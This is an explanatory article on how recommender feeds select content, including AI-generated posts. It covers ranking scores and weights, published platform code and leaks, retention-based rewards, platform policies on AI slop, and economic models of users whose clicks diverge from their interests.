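# How recommender systems select content, including content made by AI

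## How a feed selects content, and what engagement and value mean

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a large set. Music services, online shops and search engines use such systems, as do the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, where they largely determine what people read and watch. Since the early 2020s, some of the content in those feeds has come from generative AI, models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. One person using such a model can publish hundreds of posts a day, and in most feeds no editor reviews them before the ranking system determines how many people will see them.

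Early social media did little ranking. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a shift from subscription feeds to network feeds and then to algorithmic feeds. A subscription feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, a network feed also shows posts that those accounts reshare, and an algorithmic feed shows whatever a model expects the person to react to. TikTok's For You page is close to purely algorithmic, and most platforms mix all three types. In a purely algorithmic feed, an account's follower count doesn't affect how its posts perform. A new account can therefore reach a large audience, which matters to anyone who publishes AI-made posts in bulk.

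### The steps of a ranked feed

The details are proprietary, but platforms all select content in much the same sequence, according to *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022), which draws on company posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaks. The sequence begins with the inventory, the set of posts the system could show a given reader. On Facebook, this is mostly recent posts from friends, groups and followed pages. On a platform that recommends posts from strangers, it can include billions of items. Automated moderation filters remove some of these items or flag them to be ranked lower.

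Next, the system makes a shortlist using a model that needs little compute, because no model can examine a billion posts while a reader waits. Meta (2023) described how this works for Explore, the part of Instagram that shows posts from accounts a person does not follow. One neural network represents the reader as a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. Engineers train the two networks so that the lists are close together when the reader is likely to engage with the post, for example by liking it. The system then fetches the posts whose lists are closest to the reader's. A light ranking model, trained to predict which posts a heavier model would rank highest, cuts a few thousand candidates to 100, and the heavier model ranks those. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, found the same division into stages across industry, also because a method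 that takes minutes to answer is impractical however good its picks. Since the shortlisting model learns from likes and similar events, selection for engagement begins before the main ranking.

The system predicts what the reader would do with each surviving candidate. According to Meta, Facebook's main feed uses thousands of input signals and over 100 prediction models, which estimate, among other things, the chance that the reader will click, comment, share, watch to some length or hide the post. Most such predictions are based on how similar people responded to similar posts, to paraphrase the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. For a new post, the system has to rely on the content and its description, but reactions become the main basis for its predictions as they accumulate. Readers engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, so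 the predictions are poor for any one person, but they are accurate in the aggregate.

The predictions then have to become one number, the ranking score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁·P₁ + w₂·P₂ + … + wₙ·Pₙ

Each P is the predicted probability that this reader will engage with this post in a particular way, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that kind of engagement. Weights can be negative. Explore, for example, adds terms for clicks and likes and subtracts one for "see less". *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces an illustrative formula with weights of 1 for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, and penalties of 7 for probable low-quality news and 10 for probable clickbait. Because platforms use quality penalties like these, Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The weights that platforms have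 actually used are known from published code and leaks, and they vary widely. Some systems use a neural network to produce the score instead of an explicit sum. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that people still assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train the network on those values, so the weights still affect the score indirectly.

Re-ranking adjusts the order. Scores alone might fill a screen with ten posts by one author, so Explore applies rules such as not showing the same author's items in sequence. The remaining posts appear in order, and their position matters a lot because people do not read to the end. In 2016, Instagram's users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Readers concentrate on the top of a list, so small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale,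 Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out. Researchers who model feeds sometimes simplify this. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which models X's ranker, makes exposure proportional to score, up to a ceiling of 50,000 views. In that model, a post that scores twice the median gets twice the views of the median post, whereas in a real list the post just below the point where readers stop gets none.

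Last, the system learns from users' likes, skips and viewing times, which become training data. Meta says it can retrain Explore's ranking models every hour. But people can't react to posts the feed never showed them, so engagement data alone don't show whether a post got no reactions because it was dull or because nobody saw it.

### What "without human curation" means

No editor picks the posts, but people are involved at nearly every other point. They write the moderation rules, choose which kinds of engagement to predict, and either set the weights or pick the target that software tunes them towards. Explore has hundreds of adjustable parameters, and an automatic search for good settings can take more than a month. Readers supply the reactions that the whole system depends on.

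In his essay, Narayanan concludes that very little human knowledge of what makes a good recommendation now goes into the algorithms. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, still relied a little on human judgement about content. Engineers decided by hand, for example, that photos should count for more than text. Machine learning replaced those settings with patterns in behaviour, which the system can learn separately for each reader. A ranker of this kind does not generally favour human or machine authorship. If AI-generated images draw comments from a certain group of readers, the ranker will predict more comments from those readers on such images, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

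### Engagement, user value and two kinds of preference

Engagement is recorded behaviour towards a post, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it within seconds for every post shown. A company may also care about long-term advertising revenue, or about whether people will still be glad to use the product next year, but neither goal helps a machine choose between two posts now.

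User value is how good a post is for its reader by some standard other than engagement. Researchers have to say which standard they mean, since an answer to "was this worth your time?", a star rating and a measure of well-being months later can give different results. Moehring and colleagues define long-term user value by a person's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This is a philosophical choice, because it puts what people want on reflection ahead of what they want while scrolling.

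Economists draw a related distinction between revealed preference, which is what a person's behavior suggests they want, and stated preference, which is what they say they want. A feed that ranks by engagement treats clicks as revealed preferences, but the same behavior can have different explanations. Brown gives the example of someone who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next. The log records the same twelve seconds whether they enjoy such videos and would like more, found the video eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it because they hated it, or looked up from the phone because their spouse was talking.

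Platforms can improve a feed by asking people what they value. Facebook asks whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model to predict the answer for other posts and other readers. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta now uses a five-point question about how well a short Facebook video matches the viewer's interests. The predicted answers are added to the score as another weighted term, so a feed can be fully automatic and personalised and still use stated preference. But few people answer surveys, and some describe the reader they would like to be. The distinction between stated and revealed preference is also not always clear. Moehring and colleagues count purchases and upvotes as stated preference, although most economists would call a purchase a standard example of revealed preference. Moehring and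 colleagues also accept some behavioural signals, and would use impulsive ones wherever research shows that they predict better.

### Selection and how to measure it

Ranking resembles natural selection closely enough for some of the same mathematics to apply. Selection in this sense requires that the items people supply vary, that some get more exposure than others, and that successful items lead to more items like them, for example because creators copy them or engineers retrain models on them.

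Generative AI can enter at each of these places. It increases supply by making variations easy to produce, so someone who used to draw one picture can now post fifty versions and see which gets the most engagement. It can affect exposure when a language model does the ranking, or when AI agents run accounts that like and reply to posts. It also speeds up copying. Creators already move towards formats that draw engagement, as De Pasquale and colleagues note, and a generator lets them do so with one more prompt. A developer can also train the generator on data about which posts attracted an audience.

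The selection differential puts a number on the exposure step. Take any trait that can be scored for each post, such as length, anger or value to the reader. The differential is the average of the trait among posts shown, weighted by exposure, minus its average in the inventory. The same quantity has a second form:

selection differential = Cov(exposure, trait) / mean exposure

Cov is the covariance across the inventory, which is positive when posts with more of the trait get more exposure and negative when they get less. This is the covariance term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. His equation has another term for changes introduced during copying, which is also needed to describe a feed because a creator who imitates a popular post rarely reproduces it exactly. The analogy is also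 limited here because in biology the covariance is with offspring, while even a post with a million views has no descendants unless somebody copies it or trains a model on it.

A small invented example shows how the differential behaves. Four posts compete for two places on a screen. The reader would value them at +2, −1, +1 and −2, but the ranking system has no access to those values, only to its predictions of likes and replies. (The probabilities are far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.)

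| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Value to reader | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | +2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.02 | +1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 | −2 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

With a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, B and D take the two places. Their average value is −1.5 and the average over all four posts is 0, so the selection differential for value is −1.5. The covariance form gives the same result. Exposure is 1 for B and D and 0 for the others, so the covariance is −0.75 and the mean exposure is 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives −1.5. If the reply weight is 0 instead, A and C take the places and the differential is +1.5.

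Changing one weight moved the feed from the two worst posts to the two best, although the predictions in the table, the model's accuracy and the reader's tastes all stayed the same. The feed changes in steps as the reply weight rises. It shows A and C below about 0.67, A and B (a differential of +0.5) between about 0.67 and 2.67, and B and D above that. Both the feed with A and C and the feed with B and D could be called "more engaging", because the first can expect more than twice the likes of the second, and the second three times the replies of the first.

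The example assumes that the reader places less value on posts that draw replies. Surveys of real users have found that giving weight to replies does bring in unwanted posts, but the arithmetic doesn't require this. If readers replied mostly to posts they valued, the same weight of 10 would improve the feed.

### Amplification, supply share and exposure share

Amplification is how much more exposure a post, or a type of post, gets under one ranking than under a stated baseline. The amount depends on the baseline. If the feed picked two of the four posts at random, B would appear half the time. The reply-weighted ranking always shows B, so it amplifies B by a factor of two relative to random selection. If B were one of the two newest posts, a newest-first feed would also show it, so the reply-weighted ranking would not amplify B relative to that baseline.

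A newest-first feed is the usual baseline for judging a ranking, but it isn't neutral because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* notes that users who want a wide audience therefore flood the platform to stay on top. A publisher who posts AI content every ten minutes would get a lot of space in such a feed, so a ranking that treated those posts like any others could appear to suppress them by comparison.

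AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video produced mainly by a generative model. AI slop is AI-generated content that people make with little effort and publish in bulk. Researchers define slop differently, so any count of it depends on the definition used.

For a type of content such as AI-generated posts, two fractions are more useful than a raw count. Supply share is the fraction of available items that belong to the type, and exposure share is the fraction of views or recommendations that go to it. A feed favours a type only when the type's exposure share exceeds its supply share. Exposure share minus supply share equals the selection differential when AI-generated posts score 1 and all other posts score 0.

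Comparing a type of content's share of views with its share of supply guards against the common mistake of reading growth in supply as promotion by the feed. Suppose AI-generated videos grow from 10% of a platform's supply to 40%, while their share of views grows from 5% to 20%. Their share of views quadrupled entirely because their share of supply did, since at both dates they got half the views that their numbers alone would have brought. Viewers will still reasonably feel that the feed is pushing the videos at them. A type with 2% of supply and 6% of views gets three times the views that its numbers alone would bring, yet few people may notice. Neither pair of figures identifies the cause. A share of views above the share of supply can come from the weights, from the habits of the accounts that post the material, or from readers liking it.

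## What platforms' code, papers and policies reveal

### X's published code

Outsiders can check the weights in a ranking score only if a platform publishes them, as Twitter has. On 31 March 2023 Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October and would rename X that July, released much of the code behind its main feed. Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a standard engagement prediction system like those on most major platforms. The unusual part of the release was the list of weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet, 12.0 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75, according to Social Media Today, and helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*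 puts a report at roughly −369.

People have misread these weights ever since. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, said a reply was worth 27 retweets, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) repeated the figure. A reply was actually worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. The weights multiply predictions about how one reader will react, so it is a worse mistake to treat them as exchange rates between reactions a post has already received. Suppose the model gives a reader a 10% chance of liking a post and a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.037. Much of the large penalty for reports only offsets how rare they are.

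Twitter withheld the trained models and their behavioural training data, without which nobody could reproduce the feed. Critics quoted in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) objected to the omission.

In January 2026 Musk promised a new release and further releases every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code X then released was for a different system. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature. This time it withheld the model's weights, "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the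 algorithm but not the model it needs. According to X (2026), an update in May added a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end.

X's largest code release came on 13 August 2026. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that it was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one and again included the weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the repository, describes about 60 predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has 5, copying a post's link has 20 and a report has −234. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. If the reader and the author follow each other, the reply weight on the author's original posts rises to 20. The weight of an ordinary reply has therefore fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. That comparison is loose, because Phoenix replaced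 the earlier prediction model, and X sets the weights partly to offset how often people take each action.

After computing the sum, X reduces the scores of additional posts by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. An account that publishes fifty AI-made pictures in a morning therefore lowers the scores of its own posts, while fifty accounts with one picture each avoid the penalty. Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75% of their score. X can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. This can help new accounts, including those opened to post generated pictures.

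None of the terms that JOPR describes depends on whether a person or a model wrote the post. X may still treat AI-generated posts differently in code it did not release. It withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules because, it says, spammers would learn to evade them. Any filter X has for machine-written spam is probably in those systems. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists other omissions, including Phoenix's trained parameters, the code that assembles a reader's history and several cutoffs.

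This code is hard to match to the live system. In July, Musk promised that third parties would compare the two, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X let outside researchers train and run Phoenix before the August release. Their success shows that the code works, but not that X's servers run the same code with the same settings. A copy of Phoenix trained on other data would also rank posts differently. A new page called "Under the Hood" gives some users direct evidence about one step by showing them the labels that may be limiting their own posts' reach. It began as a pilot for randomly chosen accounts at least a year old.

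Even a complete copy of the system would show only the order of posts. Researchers have to give comparable groups of readers different orders and compare the groups to learn how the order affects them.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's weights became public through a leak. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing, and he presented the change as good for users' well-being. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to journalists. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported that a like had earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close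 the two people were. The documents also showed a commercial motive, since comments and original posts had been falling in 2017.

The problem was that quarrels as well as conversations produce long comments. Facebook's own data scientists warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Producers also adapted. A Polish political party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative. The team had an interest in blaming Facebook for this estimated shift, but its account illustrates how selecting posts for engagement can change what gets posted as well as what users see.

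Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had weighted the angry emoji as five likes, then cut its value in stages to zero in September 2020. Company researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity held steady. Leaked documents can contain such internal findings, which code releases leave out. But Haugen chose what to copy and reporters chose what to print, so the documents are a poor guide to how often Facebook's changes turned out well.

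### Surveys and return visits

Platforms have their own reason to distrust immediate clicks, because people who regret their visits may stop coming. Facebook's survey predictions are one response, but companies more commonly look at behaviour over a longer period. Zou and Sun reviewed 228 industrial papers whose methods companies had tested on live users, and found that companies offering news, video or music mostly want people to stay longer and come back.

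In the Netflix paper *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated that replacing the company's recommender with one based on popularity would reduce engagement by 12%. They treat engagement and variety of viewing as proxies for retention, and so for value to the firm. They decline to put a precise figure on value to users, but expect retention to reflect some benefit to them. This is more plausible at Netflix than on a free service, because subscribers pay every month to stay.

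Pinterest, where people collect images called pins, has published a more detailed account. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to recommend pins that make a person more likely to return. Returns are rare and delayed, and nobody can tell which earlier pins caused one, so the engineers looked for behaviour within a session that predicts returning and trained the ranker on that.

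To find it, they took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for what distinguished the roughly 4% who were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. They built about a thousand candidates from 174 basic measures of a day's behaviour, and used a model to predict from these which users would become that active. Given one user who did and one who did not, the model ranked the pair correctly 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

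Raw counts of clicks on pins seemed to predict that people would return. But when the engineers divided clicks by the number of pins a person had seen and compared the result with that person's usual rate, clicks predicted staying away. Saving pins and following chains of related pins predicted return under both methods. Users who went deeper also had longer sessions, and people with longer sessions came back sooner, by about 2.2 hours when the team divided sessions at five minutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these links are observational. They could partly reflect what users already planned to do, since someone planning a new kitchen may save pins and return the next day whatever the ranker does.

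They then defined three kinds of reward. The main one adds up what a user does after opening a recommended pin:

reward = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the first action after the pin, such as a save or a download, r₂ is the value of the next, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives less credit to later actions. If a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a pin followed by a save, an action worth 0 and another save gets 1 + 0 + 0.81, or 1.81. Another reward is negative and penalises pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The last reward favours pins that a person engages with even though they are unlike the person's established interests.

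The ordinary weighted sum can include predictions for the first two kinds. The team applied the last by giving some training examples double weight. They chose weights that improved retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. They tested the rewards on Pinterest's home feed in experiments that each used 1.5% of the feed's traffic and usually ran for three to four weeks.

| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent | Other results |
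|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Penalty for abandoned pins | +0.16% | +0.35% | Fewer hides and reports |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Saves on the home feed +0.42% |

Small percentage gains are normal at this scale, but the measures overlap with the rewards used to train the ranker. A session counts as "successful" if the user saves, searches, opens a pin or does something similar, so training a ranker to produce more of these actions gives it an advantage on this measure. The gain in weekly users is better evidence because it requires people to come back.

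An early failure shows the value of tracking retention as well as the home feed's overall figures. The first version of the penalty treated a visit to a pin as abandoned if it lasted less than one second. The overall figures improved, but over a longer period less active users became less engaged and less likely to return. The engineers lowered the threshold to half a second for that group, and the trend turned positive.

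Even so, return visits are still a measure of engagement, only over a longer period. They are harder to inflate than clicks, since a misleading picture can get someone to tap but is less likely to bring them back the next week. But people also return out of habit, or because their friends are there, to services they wish they used less, and Pinterest's tests included no survey that could identify these cases. Pinterest also designed the tests on the assumption that more use is better. A ranking that helped people find what they wanted in half the time would count as a failure because it would lower total time spent. The result closest to users' own judgement is the drop in hides and reports, which covers only pins bad enough to complain about.

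### Rules for AI content

Platforms that want less AI content in their feeds write separate rules for it.

Some of these rules concern money. Paying people by views gives them a reason to publish whatever a generator can produce cheaply. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, estimated that one popular YouTube slop channel earned $4.25 million a year. YouTube has since suspended the channel from a payment programme, according to The Indian Express. X has banned apps that encouraged bots by paying people to post. Such measures reduce the incentive to produce more posts, but don't lower any post's ranking score.

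Disclosure labels, by contrast, are meant for viewers. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-made content, but says that disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility for payment. Spotify says that responsible disclosure is not a reason to rank a track lower. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, concludes that disclosed AI content faces no automatic penalty compared with similar human work. Promising not to penalize disclosure makes sense, since a penalty would give creators a reason to hide their use of AI, but it does not guarantee equal reach. If viewers skip labelled videos more often, a ranker that learns from skips will show those videos less, even though both companies' statements will still be true.

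TikTok says it has automatically labelled more than 3 billion AI-generated videos, and is testing a control that lets American users see more or less AI content. Pinterest added a way to limit AI content in October 2025. These controls let users directly influence what is selected by stating a preference, but they only work on content that the platform recognises as AI-made. Newsletter writers on Substack have complained that its detection tool mistook human writing for AI.

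LinkedIn lets its users help identify AI-made content. In July 2026, after critical coverage by the news site 404 Media, it introduced a button marked "Seems Like AI Slop", according to the site's *AI Slop*. The effect on a post's reach depends on how much weight LinkedIn gives to the reports. Because users report posts they only suspect are AI-made, a person with a stiff prose style could lose readers.

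Platforms remove the worst material. Spotify said it removed 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year. That number includes bulk uploads and duplicates, which spammers could make without AI, though people often cite it as a count of AI music. Google researchers described how a video service removed 130,000 channels of low-quality content in six months. According to The Indian Express, their method looks for groups of accounts that upload at a suspicious pace or reuse the same templates, and it found 50,000 such groups. Judging accounts together can expose a publisher whose individual videos look harmless, but some experts fear it may also catch honest creators who publish a lot. YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, responded that the research did not reflect all of its defences, including protections for well-intentioned creators who use AI.

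Removal totals don't measure how much similar material stayed up or how many people saw the removed material before it was taken down. A platform could therefore report a record number of removals in a year when its users saw more slop than ever.

### Feeds of generated video

Two companies built feeds made up entirely of AI-generated content. Meta introduced Vibes, a stream of short generated videos, in September 2025. It gave little detail about ranking in its announcement, but promised that the feed would become more personal over time. Many people derided Vibes as a showcase for slop, as The Indian Express described it, but early in 2026 Meta began testing it as a separate app.

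OpenAI launched its Sora app a few days after Vibes and gave more detail about how its feed would select videos. By default, the feed would favour accounts a person followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire them to make their own. Users could also adjust the ranking by describing in ordinary language what they wanted to see. OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed.

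Predicting whether someone will make a video is quite different from ranking by viewing time, but it is still a prediction of engagement. On Sora, a video could gain exposure because the ranker predicted that people would copy it, and the app's remix button made copying easy. In most feeds, exposure and copying are separate steps. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. It found viewers asking for the prompts behind videos they admired, as OpenAI had hoped, but also creators accusing each other of theft and users who suspected that other commenters were bots. The sample includes only videos with at least ten comments, so it leaves out those that drew less discussion.

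OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app. Disney had planned to show Sora videos on its streaming service, and 404 Media concluded that nobody wants slop on a product they pay for. But each video also used OpenAI's computing power, so the closure is weak evidence about how viewers felt about the feed.

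## Models of readers whose clicks differ from their interests

A platform could predict every click correctly and still make its users worse off. Ranking by predicted behavior assumes that people do what is good for them and for each other. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which this assumption fails, either because people keep scrolling on impulse or because those who share the most determine what everyone else reads. These models can show that such failures are possible and what they depend on, but not how common they are on real platforms.

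### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it can misjudge what they want because it sees how long they stay and not what they get out of it.

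Each user has a reflective self, which plans ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄, the value of the content, is the average benefit the reflective self gets from an item while it still wants more.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another. Once it has had enough, further items bring it no benefit.
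- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When one does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- W is the benefit the user could have had elsewhere in the time one item takes.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the user stays only while the impulse lasts, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives:

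engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts what the impulsive self will do. If the utility would be negative, the user doesn't open the app and both quantities are zero.

Moreishness raises engagement and lowers utility, so a platform that lengthens sessions by increasing p alone always harms the user. A larger q raises both, provided that v̄ is greater than W. The simplest case is a user who wants exactly one item, so that q is 0. The average session is then 1/(1 − p) items and the utility is v̄ − W/(1 − p). With invented values of 5 for v̄ and 1 for W, the results are:

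| p | Average session if the user opens the app | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 item | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 items | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 items | −5, so the user stays away |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average session grows from 2 items to 5, although the content is no more valuable. A platform that raised p in small steps would see sessions lengthen until p reached 0.8, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

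More precise data on session lengths would not help the platform. Suppose v̄ is 12 and W is 1. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0 wants and sees ten items on average, and has a utility of 110. A user with q = 0 and p = 0.9 also sees ten on average but wants only one, and has a utility of 2. Because p and q affect session length in the same way, the two users are equally likely to have a session of any given length.

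### When more engagement is good for the user

Real content rarely differs only in moreishness. A funny video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. Suppose the user again wants one item, W is 1, and value rises with moreishness so that v̄ = 2 + 4p. When p is 0, the average session is 1 item and utility is 1. Utility rises to 2 when p is 0.5 and the average session is 2 items, then falls to zero when p is about 0.81 and the average session is about 5.2 items. Longer sessions therefore go with higher utility only up to an average of two items, and the session data don't show where that changes.

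Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best content, the most engaging content is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise without an impulsive self, so critics who reject the idea of two selves still have to answer that part of the argument. For example, someone with a dripping tap might watch one excellent repair video worth 5, for a utility of 4, or an average of five mediocre ones worth 1.5 each, for a utility of 2.5. The mediocre series is worse for the viewer but five times as engaging. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, ranking by engagement comes close to the best possible result.

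The number of options on a page also matters. If a page offers five videos and each has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 67%. But more options also help the reflective self find something good, so the best number depends on the content. A platform that picks the number by testing which gets the most engagement will tend to offer too many, though Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions.

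Users might protect themselves by not opening things they don't want the feed to learn from. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to this case. The reflective self decides whether to engage, and the impulsive self determines for how long, so a user who wants to train the feed has to give up something now for better recommendations later. The foresight this takes depends on how heavily the user discounts the future.

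### How sharing can crowd out the truth

In *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), the harm passes from one reader to another. Readers want to learn a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, which the model represents as a point on a line. Each reader starts with a private estimate of it, and each news item contains another estimate. Both sets of estimates form a bell curve around the truth, so most readers and most items are moderate and roughly right. Before clicking, readers can see only which side an item takes. Most prefer items on their own side, and all are more likely to click on items ranked near the top.

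After clicking, a reader may share the item. Sharing in this model includes likes and other endorsements. Only some readers ever share, and they share only items close to their own view. Readers with extreme views are more likely to be among them. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance that a reader is one who shares is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation from it and 86% at two.

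The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 point to an item's total, and a click followed by a share adds 1 + η, where η is the weight on sharing. Suppose that 10% of people who click on a moderate item share it, while 40% of those who click on an extreme one do. If η is 0, each item gets 100 points from 100 clicks. If η is 10, the moderate item gets 200 points and the extreme item gets 500. The extreme item moves up, more people click on it because of its higher position, and the most extreme of them share it in turn.

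Germano and colleagues call the result "crowding out the truth". When they raised η from 0 to 100 in simulations, the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on grew from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. They label the distance from the truth "misinformation", so an item can count towards it without containing a false statement. Total engagement also rises with η, which gives the platform a reason to set it high. Personalising the ranking for each side widens the gap between them further but has little effect on the distance from the truth.

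The result depends on the assumption that extreme readers share more. If everyone is equally likely to share, the result reverses and a higher η makes people better informed, because most readers are close to the truth and so most shares go to items close to the truth. Germano and colleagues base their assumption partly on a study of over 10 million American Facebook users. It found that people at the ideological extremes accounted for a disproportionate share of the sharing of political and other hard news, but not of sport and entertainment. The same ranking rule could therefore help people choose films but leave them worse informed about vaccines.

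In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025), simulated users' opinions shift as they watch, and adding viral content to their recommendations can reduce polarisation. This seems to conflict with the result from Germano and colleagues, but Davidson and Ye add popularity to a feed based on each user's own history, whereas Germano and colleagues change what counts as popularity. In both models, a feed that depends less on what a person or their side has liked before can bring people closer together.

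Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", which the platform would pay on every share. Sharing would remain legal and free for users, and no regulator would have to decide what is true. They argue that the platform would respond by lowering η. In the model as they define it, though, each reader clicks on one item whatever the ranking, so η affects total engagement only through the number of shares. The platform would therefore keep η at its highest level until the tax exceeded the value of a share to the platform, and then cut it to zero. A tax on all shares would also discourage useful ones, so Germano and colleagues suggest limiting it to subjects such as politics and health, although somebody would then have to decide which posts are political.

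Germano and colleagues looked for the predicted effect in surveys from around January 2018, when Facebook gave more weight to comments, reactions and reshares. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. After the change, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to place themselves outside the moderate centre (the sample average was 36%). In the United States, the increase was 4 to 7 points for Facebook users relative to users of other social media (the average was 19%). Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, also rose in Italy. The paper's text gives this rise as 0.9 of a standard deviation, but the figures in its table imply about 0.12.

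These comparisons are consistent with the model but do not test how it works. The surveys did not record what anyone saw or shared, and the Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which may have affected internet users differently, although leaving out January to March did not shrink the estimates.

### The case for trusting engagement

Economists have good reasons to prefer evidence from what people choose over what they say they want. Spending an hour on a feed means giving up an hour of something else, whereas asking for more documentaries in a survey requires no such sacrifice. People may also misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway them, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out. What they want also depends on their mood, their company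 and what else is on offer, according to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023). A click reflects those circumstances, unlike a questionnaire filled in on another day.

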